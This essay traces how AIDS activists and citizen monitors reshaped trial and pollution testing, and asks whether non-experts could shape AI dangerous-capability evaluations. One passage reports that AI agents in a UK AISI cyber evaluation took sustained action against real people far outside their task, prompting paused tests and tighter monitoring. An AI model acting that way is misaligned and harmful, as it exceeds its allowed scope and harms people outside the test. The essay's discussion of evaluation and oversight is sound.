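# How lay activists changed the testing of dangerous technologies, and whether non-experts could shape AI capability evaluations

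## What is decided when a dangerous technology is tested?

Testing a dangerous technology means using an agreed procedure to find out what it can do to people. Drug companies try new medicines on volunteers, environmental agencies sample the air around refineries, and AI developers check whether a new model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Companies and governments then use the results to decide whether to approve a product, restrict it or leave it alone. Specialists write nearly all of these tests, but a few times people with no credentials in the field have changed an official test or set up their own.

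The best-known case is the AIDS epidemic in the United States. In the 1980s patients and their allies, many of them gay men, fought for faster access to experimental drugs and then over how the drug trials were designed. *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, by the sociologist Steven Epstein (1995), traces how they gained influence. By the time it was published, activists were full voting members of the government committees that oversee AIDS drug development.

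In the 1990s, people living beside petrochemical plants began to sample their own air with "buckets", homemade devices that draw air into a plastic bag for a laboratory to analyse. Ottinger's *The Untapped Promise of Citizen Science for Environmental Policy* explains that they did this because US agencies seldom put monitors in the neighbourhoods closest to industry, and because the agencies' methods often averaged readings over periods too long to show a flare that lasted minutes or hours.

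The third case is radiation. After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan in March 2011, volunteers took their own readings and put them on public maps. One group, Safecast, built Geiger counters that people could fix to their cars.

AI systems now undergo hazard tests called dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a system can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists what evaluators look for: skill at cyberattacks, knowledge useful for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, manipulation, deception, and the ability to act without human control. Companies and governments rely partly on the results in decisions about releasing a model, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Whether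 non-specialists could legitimately have a say in these tests depends in large part on what decisions the tests involve.

### The choices inside a test

Before a hospital team treats anyone in a trial of a drug that might slow a fatal infection, it writes a protocol. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide for people who run trials, describes a protocol as a text covering the trial's rationale, aim, methods, organisation and ethics. The accompanying 34-item checklist, *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025), sets out what researchers must specify but mostly leaves the choices to them. Eight choices matter most to an outsider: which harm to look for, what to measure, on whom or where, against what comparison, for how long, what result triggers action, when to stop, and who sees the data.

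The team first decides which harm to look for. This could be death from the infection, the blindness that the infection causes in some patients, or liver damage from the drug itself. The team will not find liver damage if nobody checks for it.

Suppose a drug trial uses death as its endpoint, the outcome it is set up to measure. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the US drug regulator and the US National Institutes of Health, adds that an endpoint must also specify how and when the outcome is measured. Measuring deaths takes years. A blood count at six months would be far quicker, and a quick measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about is called a surrogate marker (the glossary's term is "surrogate endpoint"). But a drug can improve the blood count without saving anyone. American regulators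 accept this risk in some cases. For serious diseases, they can approve a drug based on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, and they have required companies to confirm the benefit in later trials.

Next, the team decides which patients to admit. It chooses 400 people aged 18 to 50 who take no other medicines. The drug's effect is easier to see in a uniform group, but a doctor can't be sure from the results how the drug would affect a 65-year-old who takes four others.

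Half the patients get the drug and half get a placebo, an inert pill that looks identical. A computer assigns each patient by chance (randomisation), so that doctors cannot put the sicker patients in one group. Any difference between the groups at the start is then due to chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce. The team also keeps patients and doctors from knowing who has which pill (blinding), since hope can affect what both report. If an older treatment exists, the team can compare the new drug with that instead, because a drug might easily beat a placebo and still be worse than what patients already have.

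The team plans to follow everyone for two years and compare deaths in the drug and placebo groups. It will call the drug effective if a gap at least as large as the one it finds would occur less than one time in twenty with a useless drug. That cut-off is a convention. At two years, 40 of the 200 patients on placebo have died, against 30 of the 200 on the drug. Luck alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five, so the drug fails the test. With four times as many patients and the same death rates, the chance would be about one in a hundred, and the drug would pass.

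At the one-year mark, 24 patients on placebo and 10 on the drug had died, a gap that luck would produce only once or twice in a hundred trials. Each extra look at the data is another chance to mistake luck for a real effect, so statisticians demand stronger evidence at an early look, but they disagree about how much stronger. With a single look at the halfway point, Stuart Pocock's rule stops the trial if luck would produce such a gap in fewer than about three in a hundred trials. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's rule sets the threshold at about one in two hundred. Given the same deaths at one year, a team using Pocock's rule stops and announces a drug that saves lives, while a team using the other rule carries on and reports a failure. Choosing between the rules means weighing the people now on placebo against future patients who need a dependable answer, and statistical training doesn't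 settle that.

Someone also has to review the interim results while a trial is running. This is usually a data monitoring committee, a small group that sees those results when the team running the trial does not. The checklist by Chan and colleagues requires a protocol to state who can see the interim results, who makes the final decision to end the trial, and where outsiders can find the data on individual patients afterwards.

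None of this makes a trial arbitrary, though sociologists of science have taken the point about convention quite far. *Put to the Test* (Marres and Stark, 2020) discusses Donald MacKenzie's 1989 study of missile accuracy testing, which concluded that anyone can always challenge a test, and that beliefs about adequate testing rest on agreement among accredited practitioners. That seems right about the one-in-twenty cut-off but less right about the number of deaths, because practitioners cannot turn 40 deaths into 30 by agreeing. So an outsider may have good grounds to dispute the endpoint or the stopping rule but none to dispute the count.

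Tests outside medicine involve the same choices. The designers of the air bucket made it fill over several minutes, because a sample lasting a few seconds could miss an odour when the wind shifted and one lasting many hours would dilute the peak. Residents rated smells out of ten and took a sample at seven or above. They then compared the results with health screening levels meant for long-term exposure, although each sample covered only minutes. This comparison is the weakest part of the method, but Ottinger defends it by arguing that the exposures kept recurring and that no standard existed for exposures of this type.

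The choice of comparison is also disputed in AI evaluations. Most developers' safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage severe risks, measure a new model against existing AI systems. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) objects that this can gradually make an intolerable risk look normal, because each model is only a little more dangerous than the last and nobody compares it with a world that has no such models. Surrogates are a problem too, since a written plan for producing a virus stands in for a finished virus roughly as the blood count stands in for survival. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, cites a study in which non-experts with an advanced AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus, compared with people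 who had only the internet. Yet a trial in which 153 people did laboratory work found no significant effect of AI on completing the whole sequence of steps. The models in that trial dated from mid-2025, and newer ones might do better.

Outside evaluators often get little time to test an AI model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the evaluation group Apollo had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators can often only send a model questions and read its answers, with no access to its internal workings and little information about how the company built it.

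Stopping rules matter in AI evaluations because the test can reach people who never joined it, which rarely happens in drug trials. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls and live monitoring that AISI added before resuming most of its work.

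### Taking part, designing and deciding

People who argue about "public involvement" in a test are often talking about different roles. A patient who takes the drug being tested is a subject, while a resident who fills a sampling bag to an agency's instructions is a data collector. Both can be indispensable to the test without having any influence on its protocol.

Shaping a test's design means changing one of the eight choices, for instance by persuading the hospital team to admit 65-year-olds or to check patients' livers. Deciding what follows from the result, such as whether to approve the drug, fine the refinery or hold back the AI model, takes legal or commercial power that the test's designers may not have.

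Institutions can easily invite people to collect data without giving them any further role. The US Environmental Protection Agency ran training sessions and published a toolkit for citizen scientists. According to Ottinger, the agency taught them its own methods without ever acknowledging that those methods missed some of the pollution they were complaining about. Medicine has moved a little further. The 2025 protocol checklist has a new item for describing how patients and the public will be involved in a trial's design, conduct and reporting, but it sets no minimum for that involvement. Of the 317 participants in the survey for the revised checklist, 17 were patients or members of the public and 198 were statisticians, epidemiologists or other methodologists.

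AIDS activists gained a real share in the design of drug trials. They also had a voice in what followed from the results, at meetings where the regulator's outside advisory panels considered drugs for approval. Epstein describes what they won as an "advisory jurisdiction", a recognised right to be heard on matters that others still control.

Decisions about AI are made mostly inside companies. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to check, before release, a developer's judgement that a model's risks are acceptable. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the rules on AI. The first is a definition of the harms and the acceptable risks, and another is a power to stop. A member of the public could therefore win every argument about how to test a model and still be unable to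 prevent the company from releasing it.

AIDS activists changed official tests, while the people who measured air and radiation mostly built rival measurements and left the official ones unchanged. The second group controlled every choice in their own tests, but then had to persuade an agency that the results mattered. Building a rival test of a leading AI model is harder, because the model usually runs on its developer's computers and the developer decides who has access and how much. The exception is open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

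### Lay people and lay experts

A lay person is someone without formal credentials in the field whose test is in question. A virologist is therefore an expert on a vaccine trial but a lay person in an argument about how a language model works. Lay people may still have relevant knowledge that no credential certifies. Someone who has lived beside a refinery for thirty years, for example, may know better than any official which nights are worst.

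A lay expert is a layperson who has learned enough of a field to argue with its specialists on technical points. Epstein (1996) argues in *Impure Science* that several AIDS activists learned so much that it became hard to say who was the layperson and who was the expert. Institutions can also change who counts as an expert when they start to accept another qualification, such as speaking for the patients a trial needs to recruit, as a reason to listen.

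Epstein reports a divide inside the New York chapter of ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, between "lay expert" activists and "lay lay" ones. He suggests that the lay experts could hardly have sat on government committees without coming to see things more as the researchers did. He also points out that activists, people with AIDS and trial participants overlapped but were never the same group. A committee that recruits a lay expert gets someone who can follow the statistics, but it may still know little about what most patients would choose.

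## How did AIDS activists change the design of drug trials?

Researchers tested AZT, the first drug approved against the AIDS virus, in the standard way, by comparing it with a placebo. In 1986 Margaret Fischl of the University of Miami and colleagues at other centres gave AZT to 145 people who had AIDS or symptoms of it, and a placebo to 137 others. When the trial's monitoring board reviewed the results that September, 19 people on placebo had died, compared with one on AZT. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than once in ten thousand trials. The board concluded that keeping anyone on placebo would be unethical, and the trial ended early. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, approved AZT six months later.

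According to Epstein's *Impure Science*, many patients objected to this trial because enough people on placebo had to fall ill and die before the researchers could prove that AZT worked. Participants also had to go without other medicines, so that nothing else could explain a difference between the groups. Mathilde Krim, a cancer researcher who co-chaired the American Foundation for AIDS Research, called the trial "an insult to morality".

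Douglas Richman, who ran the San Diego part of the AZT trial, had a good argument for comparing treated patients with untreated ones. For the first six weeks, AZT made no difference to how often patients caught the infections that kill people with AIDS, and it took longer to affect survival. Doctors who gave everyone AZT and watched would probably have decided that it was toxic and useless. Krim and others replied that researchers could compare treated patients with the records of similar patients from earlier years. The FDA often accepted such comparisons, but they were unreliable for AIDS because doctors were getting better at managing the disease so quickly that earlier patients were a poor match for current ones.

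Some participants tried to avoid taking only the placebo. They pooled their pills with other people in the trial so that everyone would get some AZT. In Miami, they opened the capsules and tasted them, because AZT was bitter and the placebo was sweet. The manufacturer, Burroughs Wellcome, then made the placebo bitter too, after which patients reportedly took their pills to local chemists for analysis.

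### How strict rules led patients to cheat

AIDS researchers applied the usual preference for uniform groups very strictly. They turned away people whose blood results fell outside a set range or who had taken certain medicines in the past. Some threatened to expel participants who took even an aspirin without permission. Jim Eigo, a member of ACT UP in New York, told a 1990 meeting of trial specialists that one site had screened 150 people with AIDS for a trial of the drug ddI and found that three qualified.

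Terry Sutton, a San Francisco activist, was going blind from cytomegalovirus retinitis, an eye infection common in people with AIDS. He wanted to join a trial of a drug he thought might save his sight. The researchers refused him because he had already tried another drug for the infection, without success, and they feared that earlier treatment would bias their results. In 1989, shortly before he died, Sutton told the gay press that "you only get to be a pure subject once" and that his roommate was putting off all treatment to stay eligible for the best trial when it came.

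Sutton's roommate was responding sensibly to a bad incentive. Under a rule like this, a patient who treats an infection early loses the chance to get a better drug later, unless he hides what he has taken. If he hides it, the researchers' records will look clean but be wrong.

Patients who secretly take the drug to avoid being left on placebo cause a different problem, because they make the drug's effect harder to detect. In the hospital trial described earlier, 20 per cent of patients die on placebo and 15 per cent on the drug. If a quarter of the placebo group do this, that group's death rate falls and the gap shrinks from five percentage points to less than four. Halving a gap roughly quadruples the number of patients needed to detect it, and shrinking it by a quarter raises the number by nearly 80 per cent, so everyone waits longer for the result.

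In 1988 Martin Delaney, who ran a San Francisco treatment group called Project Inform, presented the activists' case to the Infectious Diseases Society of America. He argued that because a trial was often the only way to get a new drug, trials were filling up with people who lied to get in, mixed their pills and dropped out if they learned they were on placebo. If patients could get the drug elsewhere, he said, those who still volunteered would follow the rules. But Ellen Cooper, who headed the FDA's antiviral drug division, thought controlled trials would slow down or stop if patients could easily get an experimental drug outside them.

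It isn't clear how much cheating there was. Paul Volberding of the University of California at San Francisco led a later trial of AZT in people who had the virus but no symptoms. Blood tests found AZT in so few placebo patients that he called drug sharing "an incredibly small problem". He also pointed out that such sharing can only make a drug look less effective than it is. But a test for AZT would not detect other drugs, and one man in the same trial told a reporter that he was secretly taking dextran sulfate, an unapproved drug sold through the treatment underground.

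Slow recruitment was easier to see. By April 1987 the federal trials had enrolled 350 patients, although officials had promised 1,000 by the start of that year. Narrow entry rules were part of the cause, but officials also had to rewrite their plans once AZT was on the market, because they could no longer give patients with advanced AIDS a placebo.

### What replaced the old rules

Activists wanted researchers to admit a wider range of patients, and David Byar, a senior statistician at the National Cancer Institute, gave them the technical argument. Randomisation puts people with unusual blood results in both groups, so admitting them doesn't favour either group. Admitting them also shows doctors whether the patients who will actually take the drug can tolerate it. Volberding described this as a trade-off between a quicker trial and a result that applies to more people.

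In October 1990 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published two articles that supported much of the activists' programme. Byar and other statisticians called for more flexible entry rules and said that a trial did not need a uniform group of participants. Thomas Merigan, an AIDS researcher at Stanford, wrote that entry criteria should be as broad as scientifically possible, and that nobody in a trial should go without treatment for other infections. Epstein treats these articles as a sign of how far opinion had moved. They are good evidence of how leading researchers now thought trials should be designed, but weaker evidence of how many protocols had changed.

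Under Merigan's second point, trials would no longer ban other medicines. Byar had argued that as long as chance decides who gets the test drug, patients in both groups can take other treatments without spoiling the comparison. Rebecca Smith of ACT UP described a man who believed AZT was holding off his dementia. His doctor told him he would have to give it up to join a trial of a drug that might save his eyesight. With Smith's support, he asked whether there was any medical reason not to take both, and whether anyone had studied them together. He ended up in a new study that alternated the two drugs.

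Activists also pushed for trial subjects to better represent the people who had AIDS. In 1989 the journalist Robert Steinbrook obtained federal records and reported in the *Los Angeles Times* that black and Latino people made up 42 per cent of adult patients in the United States but 20 per cent of the subjects in federal AIDS trials. People who injected drugs were 28 per cent of patients and 11 per cent of subjects. Until 1986 researchers had routinely barred women "of childbearing age" because they feared harming a fetus or being sued, and many continued to do so after the rule changed. Jonathan Wadleigh, an activist with haemophilia, found a less visible exclusion in standard protocol wording, which ruled out anyone with raised liver enzymes. People with haemophilia often have raised liver enzymes, and he campaigned to loosen the wording.

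Progress in widening enrolment was slow, partly because the obstacles went beyond the trial protocols. In 1991 New York activists reported that women were 6.7 per cent of participants in the federal trials but 9.8 per cent of official AIDS cases. Five of the thirteen cities with the most cases had no federal trial unit. Many African Americans did not want to volunteer because they remembered the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors had left black men's syphilis untreated for decades.

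Eigo and other New York activists devised the "parallel track", the change that most directly answered Delaney's complaint. Once a drug had passed its first small safety tests, people who could not or would not join the main trial could get it free while the trial went on. Previously, patients outside a trial had relied on the FDA's narrower "compassionate use" rules. Anthony Fauci, whose institute ran the federal AIDS trials, backed the idea in June 1989 and proposed to start with ddI. He had shared Cooper's fear that no patients would enrol in the trials, but now said there was no need "to hold a gun to their heads".

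Later events partly supported both sides. The first large trial of ddI ran to completion, even though the FDA had by then approved the drug based on blood counts. But nobody controlled access to a related drug, ddC. Underground laboratories made it cheaply, and "buyers clubs", which sold unapproved medicines to patients, distributed it. The head of one club thought that as many as 10,000 people were taking bootleg ddC by late 1991, and trial experts complained that this threatened the studies under way. A free official supply for people outside a trial seems compatible with good research, but an unlimited unofficial supply may not be.

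One of the activists' loudest demands in 1988 was an end to placebo trials. It largely failed, and the statisticians persuaded the activists instead. By 1991 Eigo accepted that a short placebo trial could sometimes settle an important question fast, and Epstein reports that nearly all treatment activists came to support placebos where no treatment had yet proved effective. Eigo's more modest and probably more useful alternative was that every group in a trial should be one that a well-informed patient would be willing to join.

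### Trials run by local doctors and patients

Some doctors and patients stopped waiting for the federal programme and ran trials themselves. San Francisco physicians with many AIDS patients had formed the County Community Consortium in 1985 and later began organising studies through their own practices. In New York, people with AIDS and sympathetic doctors opened the Community Research Initiative in May 1987. Patients there helped decide which drugs to test and how to use placebos, so they influenced more of the protocol than activists ever did in the federal trials.

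Their big success was aerosolised pentamidine, an inhaled drug to prevent pneumocystis pneumonia, the deadliest AIDS-related infection. Federal researchers rated a trial of it a high priority in February 1987 but did not begin recruiting patients until June 1988. Meanwhile, the activist Michael Callen asked Fauci to issue guidelines recommending the drug. Fauci refused because there were no data showing that it worked. Callen went back to the New York group and told its board that they would have to test the drug themselves.

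The New York group tested the drug, and so did the San Francisco doctors, whose request for money Fauci's institute had turned down. The San Francisco trial compared three doses and gave nobody a placebo. FDA staff visited the New York office, reviewed its methods and paperwork, and were satisfied. In 1989 the agency approved the drug for prevention using data from both cities. According to Epstein, it had never before approved a drug solely on community-based research. A presidential commission had already urged the government to fund such programmes directly, and Fauci now said that their work fitted the mission of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), his institute's parent body.

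Running a trial without researchers' usual safeguards could also go badly. In 1989 Project Inform gave 42 people in three cities "Compound Q", a drug derived from a Chinese cucumber. The drug had killed infected cells in the test tube, but two participants fell into comas. Volberding, who was directing the official study of the drug, said, "It doesn't take a genius to hand out drugs." The FDA investigated but let the project continue. Delaney defended it as research under real-world conditions, because participants could take other medicines. But with no placebo group and so few people, the project could show little about whether the drug helped. Delaney admitted in 1990 that getting answers took longer than he had thought.

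### Why researchers listened

Most of the activists had no scientific training when they started, so they had to learn the vocabulary. Mark Harrington had studied German culture at Harvard and was writing film scripts when he joined ACT UP in New York. He stayed up one night listing every word he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other members. Activists often began with a single protocol that someone had asked a patient to join, then learned how the drug acted and how the government tested it. They made mistakes. Richman recalled that Harrington's first talk to the researchers was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it. Richman later called Harrington a "very sophisticated important contributor".

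Learning the language is the first of four tactics that Epstein identifies in his 1995 article. It gave activists access to discussions with researchers, whose professional habits made them feel bound to answer a competent argument. Competence alone often fails to influence government agencies, but the activists also had something else that researchers needed.

This came from the second tactic, speaking for patients. However a team designs its trial, it gets no result unless enough people enrol, take the right pills and stay to the end. Researchers tended to treat missed doses and medicines taken in secret as a problem of managing difficult patients, while activists saw them as evidence that the patients had never really agreed to the trial. Smith produced a booklet explaining what people with HIV should ask before joining a trial. A group that gave such advice could help fill a trial, and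 researchers had reason to believe activists who warned that patients would stay away from one they disliked.

Fauci said that the activists had "an extraordinary instinct" for what would work in the community, and probably a better feel for a workable trial than the investigators had. This knowledge was useful and also gave the activists bargaining power. But their power was limited because they needed the trials too. If patients boycotted a study, they would lose whatever it might have found. Epstein therefore describes the two sides as dependent on each other.

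The third tactic was to combine an ethical argument with a methodological one. Activists asked for more women and more black and Latino patients in trials. They said that it was unfair to keep people away from drugs that might help them, and that doctors could not tell from a trial limited mostly to white men how the drug would work in everyone else. A researcher who dismissed the first argument as politics still had to deal with the second. But Cooper pointed out that people differ in countless ways, and that nobody had shown in advance that race and sex were the differences that would change how a drug worked.

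Finally, activists took sides in a dispute specialists were already having. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a Yale professor and an authority on trials, had described two views of what a trial is for. On the "fastidious" view, researchers should use uniform subjects and remove as much ambiguity as they can to get a clean answer. On the "pragmatic" view, a trial should copy the mixed patients and untidy treatment of ordinary practice, because doctors will apply the result there. An ethicist at Yale repeated the distinction in a book, where John James, a former computer programmer who edited the newsletter *AIDS Treatment News*, found it. He explained it to his readers in 1988, and activists who wanted broader trials could then cite Feinstein in support.

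They soon had allies inside the government. Susan Ellenberg, the chief statistician for the federal AIDS trials, picked up ACT UP's plan for treatment research at a conference in Montreal in June 1989. She noted many of the activists' misunderstandings in the margins, but in many places she was surprised that the trials were not already doing what they asked. She shared the plan with other statisticians and invited activists to join their working group. "What the activists wanted pretty much was what we wanted too," she told Epstein.

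Broader entry rules and permission to take other medicines were already common in cancer trials, and statisticians who had moved from cancer to AIDS knew it. Byar recalled people responding to his 1990 article by saying that they already knew all this. He replied that there was plenty of evidence that "if they knew it, they weren't using it". Smith said that statisticians had been trying to make many of the same points as the activists for years. The activists seem to have added pressure to a case that statisticians had largely made already, and neither group would probably have got as far alone. It is unclear how long the reforms would have taken without the protests.

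The activists' pressure worked best on research that needed patients. In the 1990s they turned to laboratory work on the virus, hoping for better drugs to test, but biologists who study infected cells in a dish don't have to recruit anyone. In *The guinea pigs who fashioned their trials* (Times Higher Education, 1997), a review of *Impure Science*, Jon Turney notes that molecular biologists were happier than trial doctors to discuss their work with activists, but also tended to make a good case for carrying on as they were.

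### From the street to the committee table

On 11 October 1988 more than a thousand demonstrators surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. Some lay down under mock tombstones, one of which read "I got the placebo. R.I.P." Police arrested about two hundred people. ACT UP had prepared a 35-page handbook on how the agency approved drugs and what should change. The demonstrators wanted access to drugs after the first safety tests, trials open to every affected group, and permission for participants to take medicines to prevent other infections.

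Two weeks later activists met FDA officials. David Barr, a lawyer in the New York group, recalled that they brought only about five of their forty demands. He thought officials treated the activists differently because of the protest and because they now understood the issues. Conservatives at the Heritage Foundation and the *Wall Street Journal* wanted a weaker FDA for their own reasons, so the agency was under attack from both left and right. This helped the activists mainly with access to drugs, as conservatives had much less interest in who qualified for a trial.

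Activists then turned to the NIH, where researchers decided which drugs to test and how. The NIH was a harder target for a protest because the public could picture a regulator withholding medicine more easily than a committee choosing the wrong study. About a thousand people demonstrated there on 21 May 1990. Some occupied the office of Daniel Hoth, who ran the AIDS trials programme, and police arrested 82. Before the protest, activists had discussed having dinner with Fauci to warn him about it and tell him they still wanted to work with him afterwards.

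The activists wanted seats on the committees that set the programme's priorities. Harrington complained that a small circle of virologists made the decisions in private and spent most of the money on huge trials of AZT and similar drugs, leaving too little for researchers who studied the other infections. Many of the researchers did not want activists in the room. One asked what would happen to a serious scientific discussion if somebody turned up convinced that an unproven drug was "the greatest thing since sliced bread".

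In late 1989 New York activists walked into a closed meeting. Officials offered them a Community Constituency Group, an advisory body that would attend the programme's quarterly meetings. The activists wanted more, and after they had campaigned for a year, Fauci overruled the researchers. He opened all the meetings and gave each of the group's 22 members a regular seat on one of the programme's committees, including the executive committee that made the final decisions. In return, he wanted the activists to tone down their rhetoric. Activists on these committees could now vote on which studies received money. This mattered more than changing any single entry rule, because it gave them a say in which questions researchers asked.

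### Whom the activists spoke for

The activists' influence depended on their claim to speak for patients, which was only partly true. The sociologist Gilbert Elbaz surveyed 413 members of ACT UP in New York and found that 80 per cent were men and 78 per cent were white. More than a third had done some postgraduate study, and most did not have HIV. Michelle Roland, a San Francisco activist who later trained as a doctor, told Epstein, "I never represented 'people with AIDS.' I represented activists."

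The activists who dealt with researchers were an even narrower group, and Roland remarked on how much they resembled the people they were fighting. ACT UP's "lay experts" had easier access to officials than its "lay lay" members. Men from the group met regularly with Fauci's officials, but members of its Women's Caucus had to stage a sit-in in Hoth's office to get a meeting. Women from ACT UP later proposed a six-month halt to all face-to-face meetings with the government. Harrington could not believe that people wanted to give up their access just after winning it. He and others left to form a smaller organisation, the Treatment Action Group. ACT UP's San Francisco chapter had also split, partly over whether to concentrate on drugs or also address inequalities in American health care.

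The Community Constituency Group was meant to include people ACT UP lacked, with seats for racial minorities, women, people with haemophilia and people who injected drugs. Its members disagreed with one another, and one committee meeting broke up over a planned trial to test whether giving AZT to pregnant women would keep the virus from passing to their babies. Members of the Women's Caucus, most of them white, called the trial unethical and said it put fetuses ahead of women. African American women who were helping to run the trial denounced them, and several of the group's black and Latino members called ACT UP racist. A committee with only one patient representative would have heard only one of these views.

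Nearly everything known about these disputes comes from the groups that Epstein studied. In *AIDS and Objectivity*, a largely admiring 1997 review in Issues in Science and Technology, Eric Feldman objects that Epstein's book generalises about "AIDS activists" from a few gay organisations and hardly covers anything outside the United States. The criticism is fair, and matters most for patients who never joined a group. We can learn much less from Epstein's sources about what a woman in Houston who injected drugs would have wanted from a trial than about what Harrington and Delaney wanted.

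Even the people who did get seats started with very different experience of research. Barr called the Community Constituency Group "a great experiment", but some members who had AIDS and knew the disease well had never come across a clinical trial. Harrington and Delaney, who sat on the same body, had by then been arguing with researchers for years.

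## Did the changed drug trials give better answers?

Broader entry rules made AIDS trials easier to join and their results easier to apply. But how much researchers learned about the new drugs depended more on what they measured. In 1991 activists also persuaded the FDA to start approving AIDS drugs because they raised a blood count, before anyone knew whether the drugs kept people alive.

CD4 cells are the white blood cells that HIV gradually destroys. A healthy adult usually has more than 500 in each cubic millimetre of blood, and the infections that kill people with AIDS become common below about 200. An advantage of the CD4 count as a surrogate marker was that it changed within weeks. John James called trials that waited for deaths or serious infections "dinosaur trials". According to Epstein, the newsletter of Martin Delaney's Project Inform compared waiting for proof to studying combustion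 while the house burns down. James and Delaney wanted the FDA to approve drugs based on CD4 counts and make companies prove the benefit afterwards.

Susan Ellenberg, the statistician who had welcomed ACT UP's research plan, saw a gap in this argument. A low CD4 count predicts that someone will soon fall ill, but a drug that raises the count won't necessarily keep that person well. Cardiologists had just seen a similar problem. People with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die after a heart attack, so doctors gave them drugs to steady the heartbeat. The drugs did so, but they also sharply raised the death rate, as the FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, recalled in his *IOM 25th Anniversary Lecture* (1994).

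In February 1991 Anastasios Tsiatis, a Harvard statistician, showed the FDA's advisers a new analysis of the first AZT trial. Patients whose CD4 counts rose on AZT did better than those whose counts did not, but the rise explained only part of the drug's benefit. The advisers unanimously accepted CD4 counts as evidence for judging drugs of AZT's type.

The first drug to benefit was ddI, which the FDA approved in October 1991 based on small early trials and interim results from a larger one. In the larger trial, patients who stayed on AZT kept losing CD4 cells, while those who switched to ddI had gained about 15 per cubic millimetre after eight weeks. Six months later, the full results showed that switching did help patients, which supported the FDA's decision.

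The FDA approved ddC for use with AZT in June 1992, on weaker evidence. One of the main studies had 56 patients, six dose combinations and no control group. Mark Harrington represented the community on the advisory panel. In *Ten Texts on Saquinavir* (2001), he recalls seeing no evidence that ddC was safe or effective. He voted for the combination anyway, because most of the activists he had met the night before wanted it.

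The results of a larger trial, ACTG 155, came out in June 1993. Among patients on AZT, 42 per cent had become seriously ill or died, compared with 43 per cent on ddC and 39 per cent on both drugs, differences that could easily be due to chance. Yet the combination had raised CD4 counts more than either drug alone. Margaret Fischl, who led the trial, told a conference in Berlin that the combination did help patients who had started with higher CD4 counts. Activists in the audience objected that she was rescuing a failed trial by picking a favourable subgroup. Her team replied that they had chosen the subgroups before seeing the results, but Harrington pointed out that this subgroup had the fewest illnesses and deaths, which made its comparison the least reliable.

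Delta, a large trial in Europe and Australia, found in the mid-1990s that adding ddC to AZT prolonged life in people who had never taken AZT. Most patients in ACTG 155 had taken AZT for a long time, and their virus may already have been resistant. Harrington's Treatment Action Group (TAG) therefore overstated the case when it later wrote, in *TAG at 20*, that the benefits of ddC were "nonexistent".

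### How a count can rise without anyone living longer

The most important evidence against CD4 counts came from two trials of AZT (also called zidovudine) in people who had HIV but no symptoms. Paul Volberding and colleagues described the American trial, ACTG 019, in *Zidovudine in asymptomatic human immunodeficiency virus infection* (1990). All the participants had counts below 500. The researchers gave 428 of them a placebo, 453 a low dose of AZT and 457 a high dose. After an average of 55 weeks, 33 people on placebo had developed AIDS, compared with 11 on the low dose and 14 on the high dose. CD4 counts also rose on AZT.

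The trial's monitoring board stopped it in August 1989. The FDA then extended AZT's approval to everyone with HIV and a CD4 count below 500, which increased the potential market more than tenfold. But the trial was too short to show whether early treatment helped people live longer, as Volberding's team acknowledged.

Researchers in Britain, Ireland and France were already running a similar trial, Concorde, and decided to continue. They assigned 877 people to take AZT immediately and 872 to take a placebo, deferring AZT until they fell ill. After the American result, they also let doctors give AZT to people in the deferred group whose CD4 counts stayed low. Half the participants were in the trial for more than 3.3 years. *Concorde* (Concorde Coordinating Committee, 1994) reported that 92 per cent of the immediate group and 94 per cent of the deferred group survived for three years. In both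 groups, 18 per cent had developed AIDS or died by then. Yet the immediate group's CD4 counts were about 29 cells higher at three months and stayed higher for up to three years.

Critics in the United States reasonably worried that AZT use by 418 people in the deferred group could have hidden a benefit of starting early, but most of those people took it late. Before they fell ill, people in the immediate group spent 81 per cent of their time on AZT, against 16 per cent in the deferred group. The results also fit those of ACTG 019 better than they seemed to during the argument at the time, because Concorde too showed signs of an early delay in illness, which faded as the trial went on.

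A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose two people each have a count of 440 and lose 60 cells a year. AZT stops the fall for one year, then no longer works because the virus has become resistant. The first person takes AZT immediately, stays at 440 for a year, and then declines to 200 by the end of year five. The second waits until the count reaches 200 at the end of year four, takes AZT, and is still at 200 a year later. From the end of year one to the end of year four, the first person's count is 60 cells higher. By the end of year five, both are at 200 and neither can benefit further from AZT. Researchers who compared counts at year three would therefore recommend early treatment, even though a later comparison of deaths would show no advantage.

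The Concorde committee suggested two other explanations. AZT might have moved poorly functioning CD4 cells into the blood, where they added to the count without fighting infection, or the gain might have been too small to matter. The committee couldn't tell which was right, but it pointed out that if it had used CD4 counts as the main measure, it might have stopped the trial early and announced a benefit that did not exist.

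A threefold difference in AIDS cases would have put any monitoring board under pressure to end ACTG 019 early, with or without activists. Activists may have added to the pressure. Martin Hirsch, one of the researchers in charge of the American programme, said he and his colleagues would have been "strung up on trees" for withholding the results. But lay involvement does not always shorten trials. The British working party on AIDS trials had four lay members, and Concorde continued for more than three years after the American trial stopped. Concorde's organisers finally told participants which pills they were taking because participants and doctors were pressing them to.

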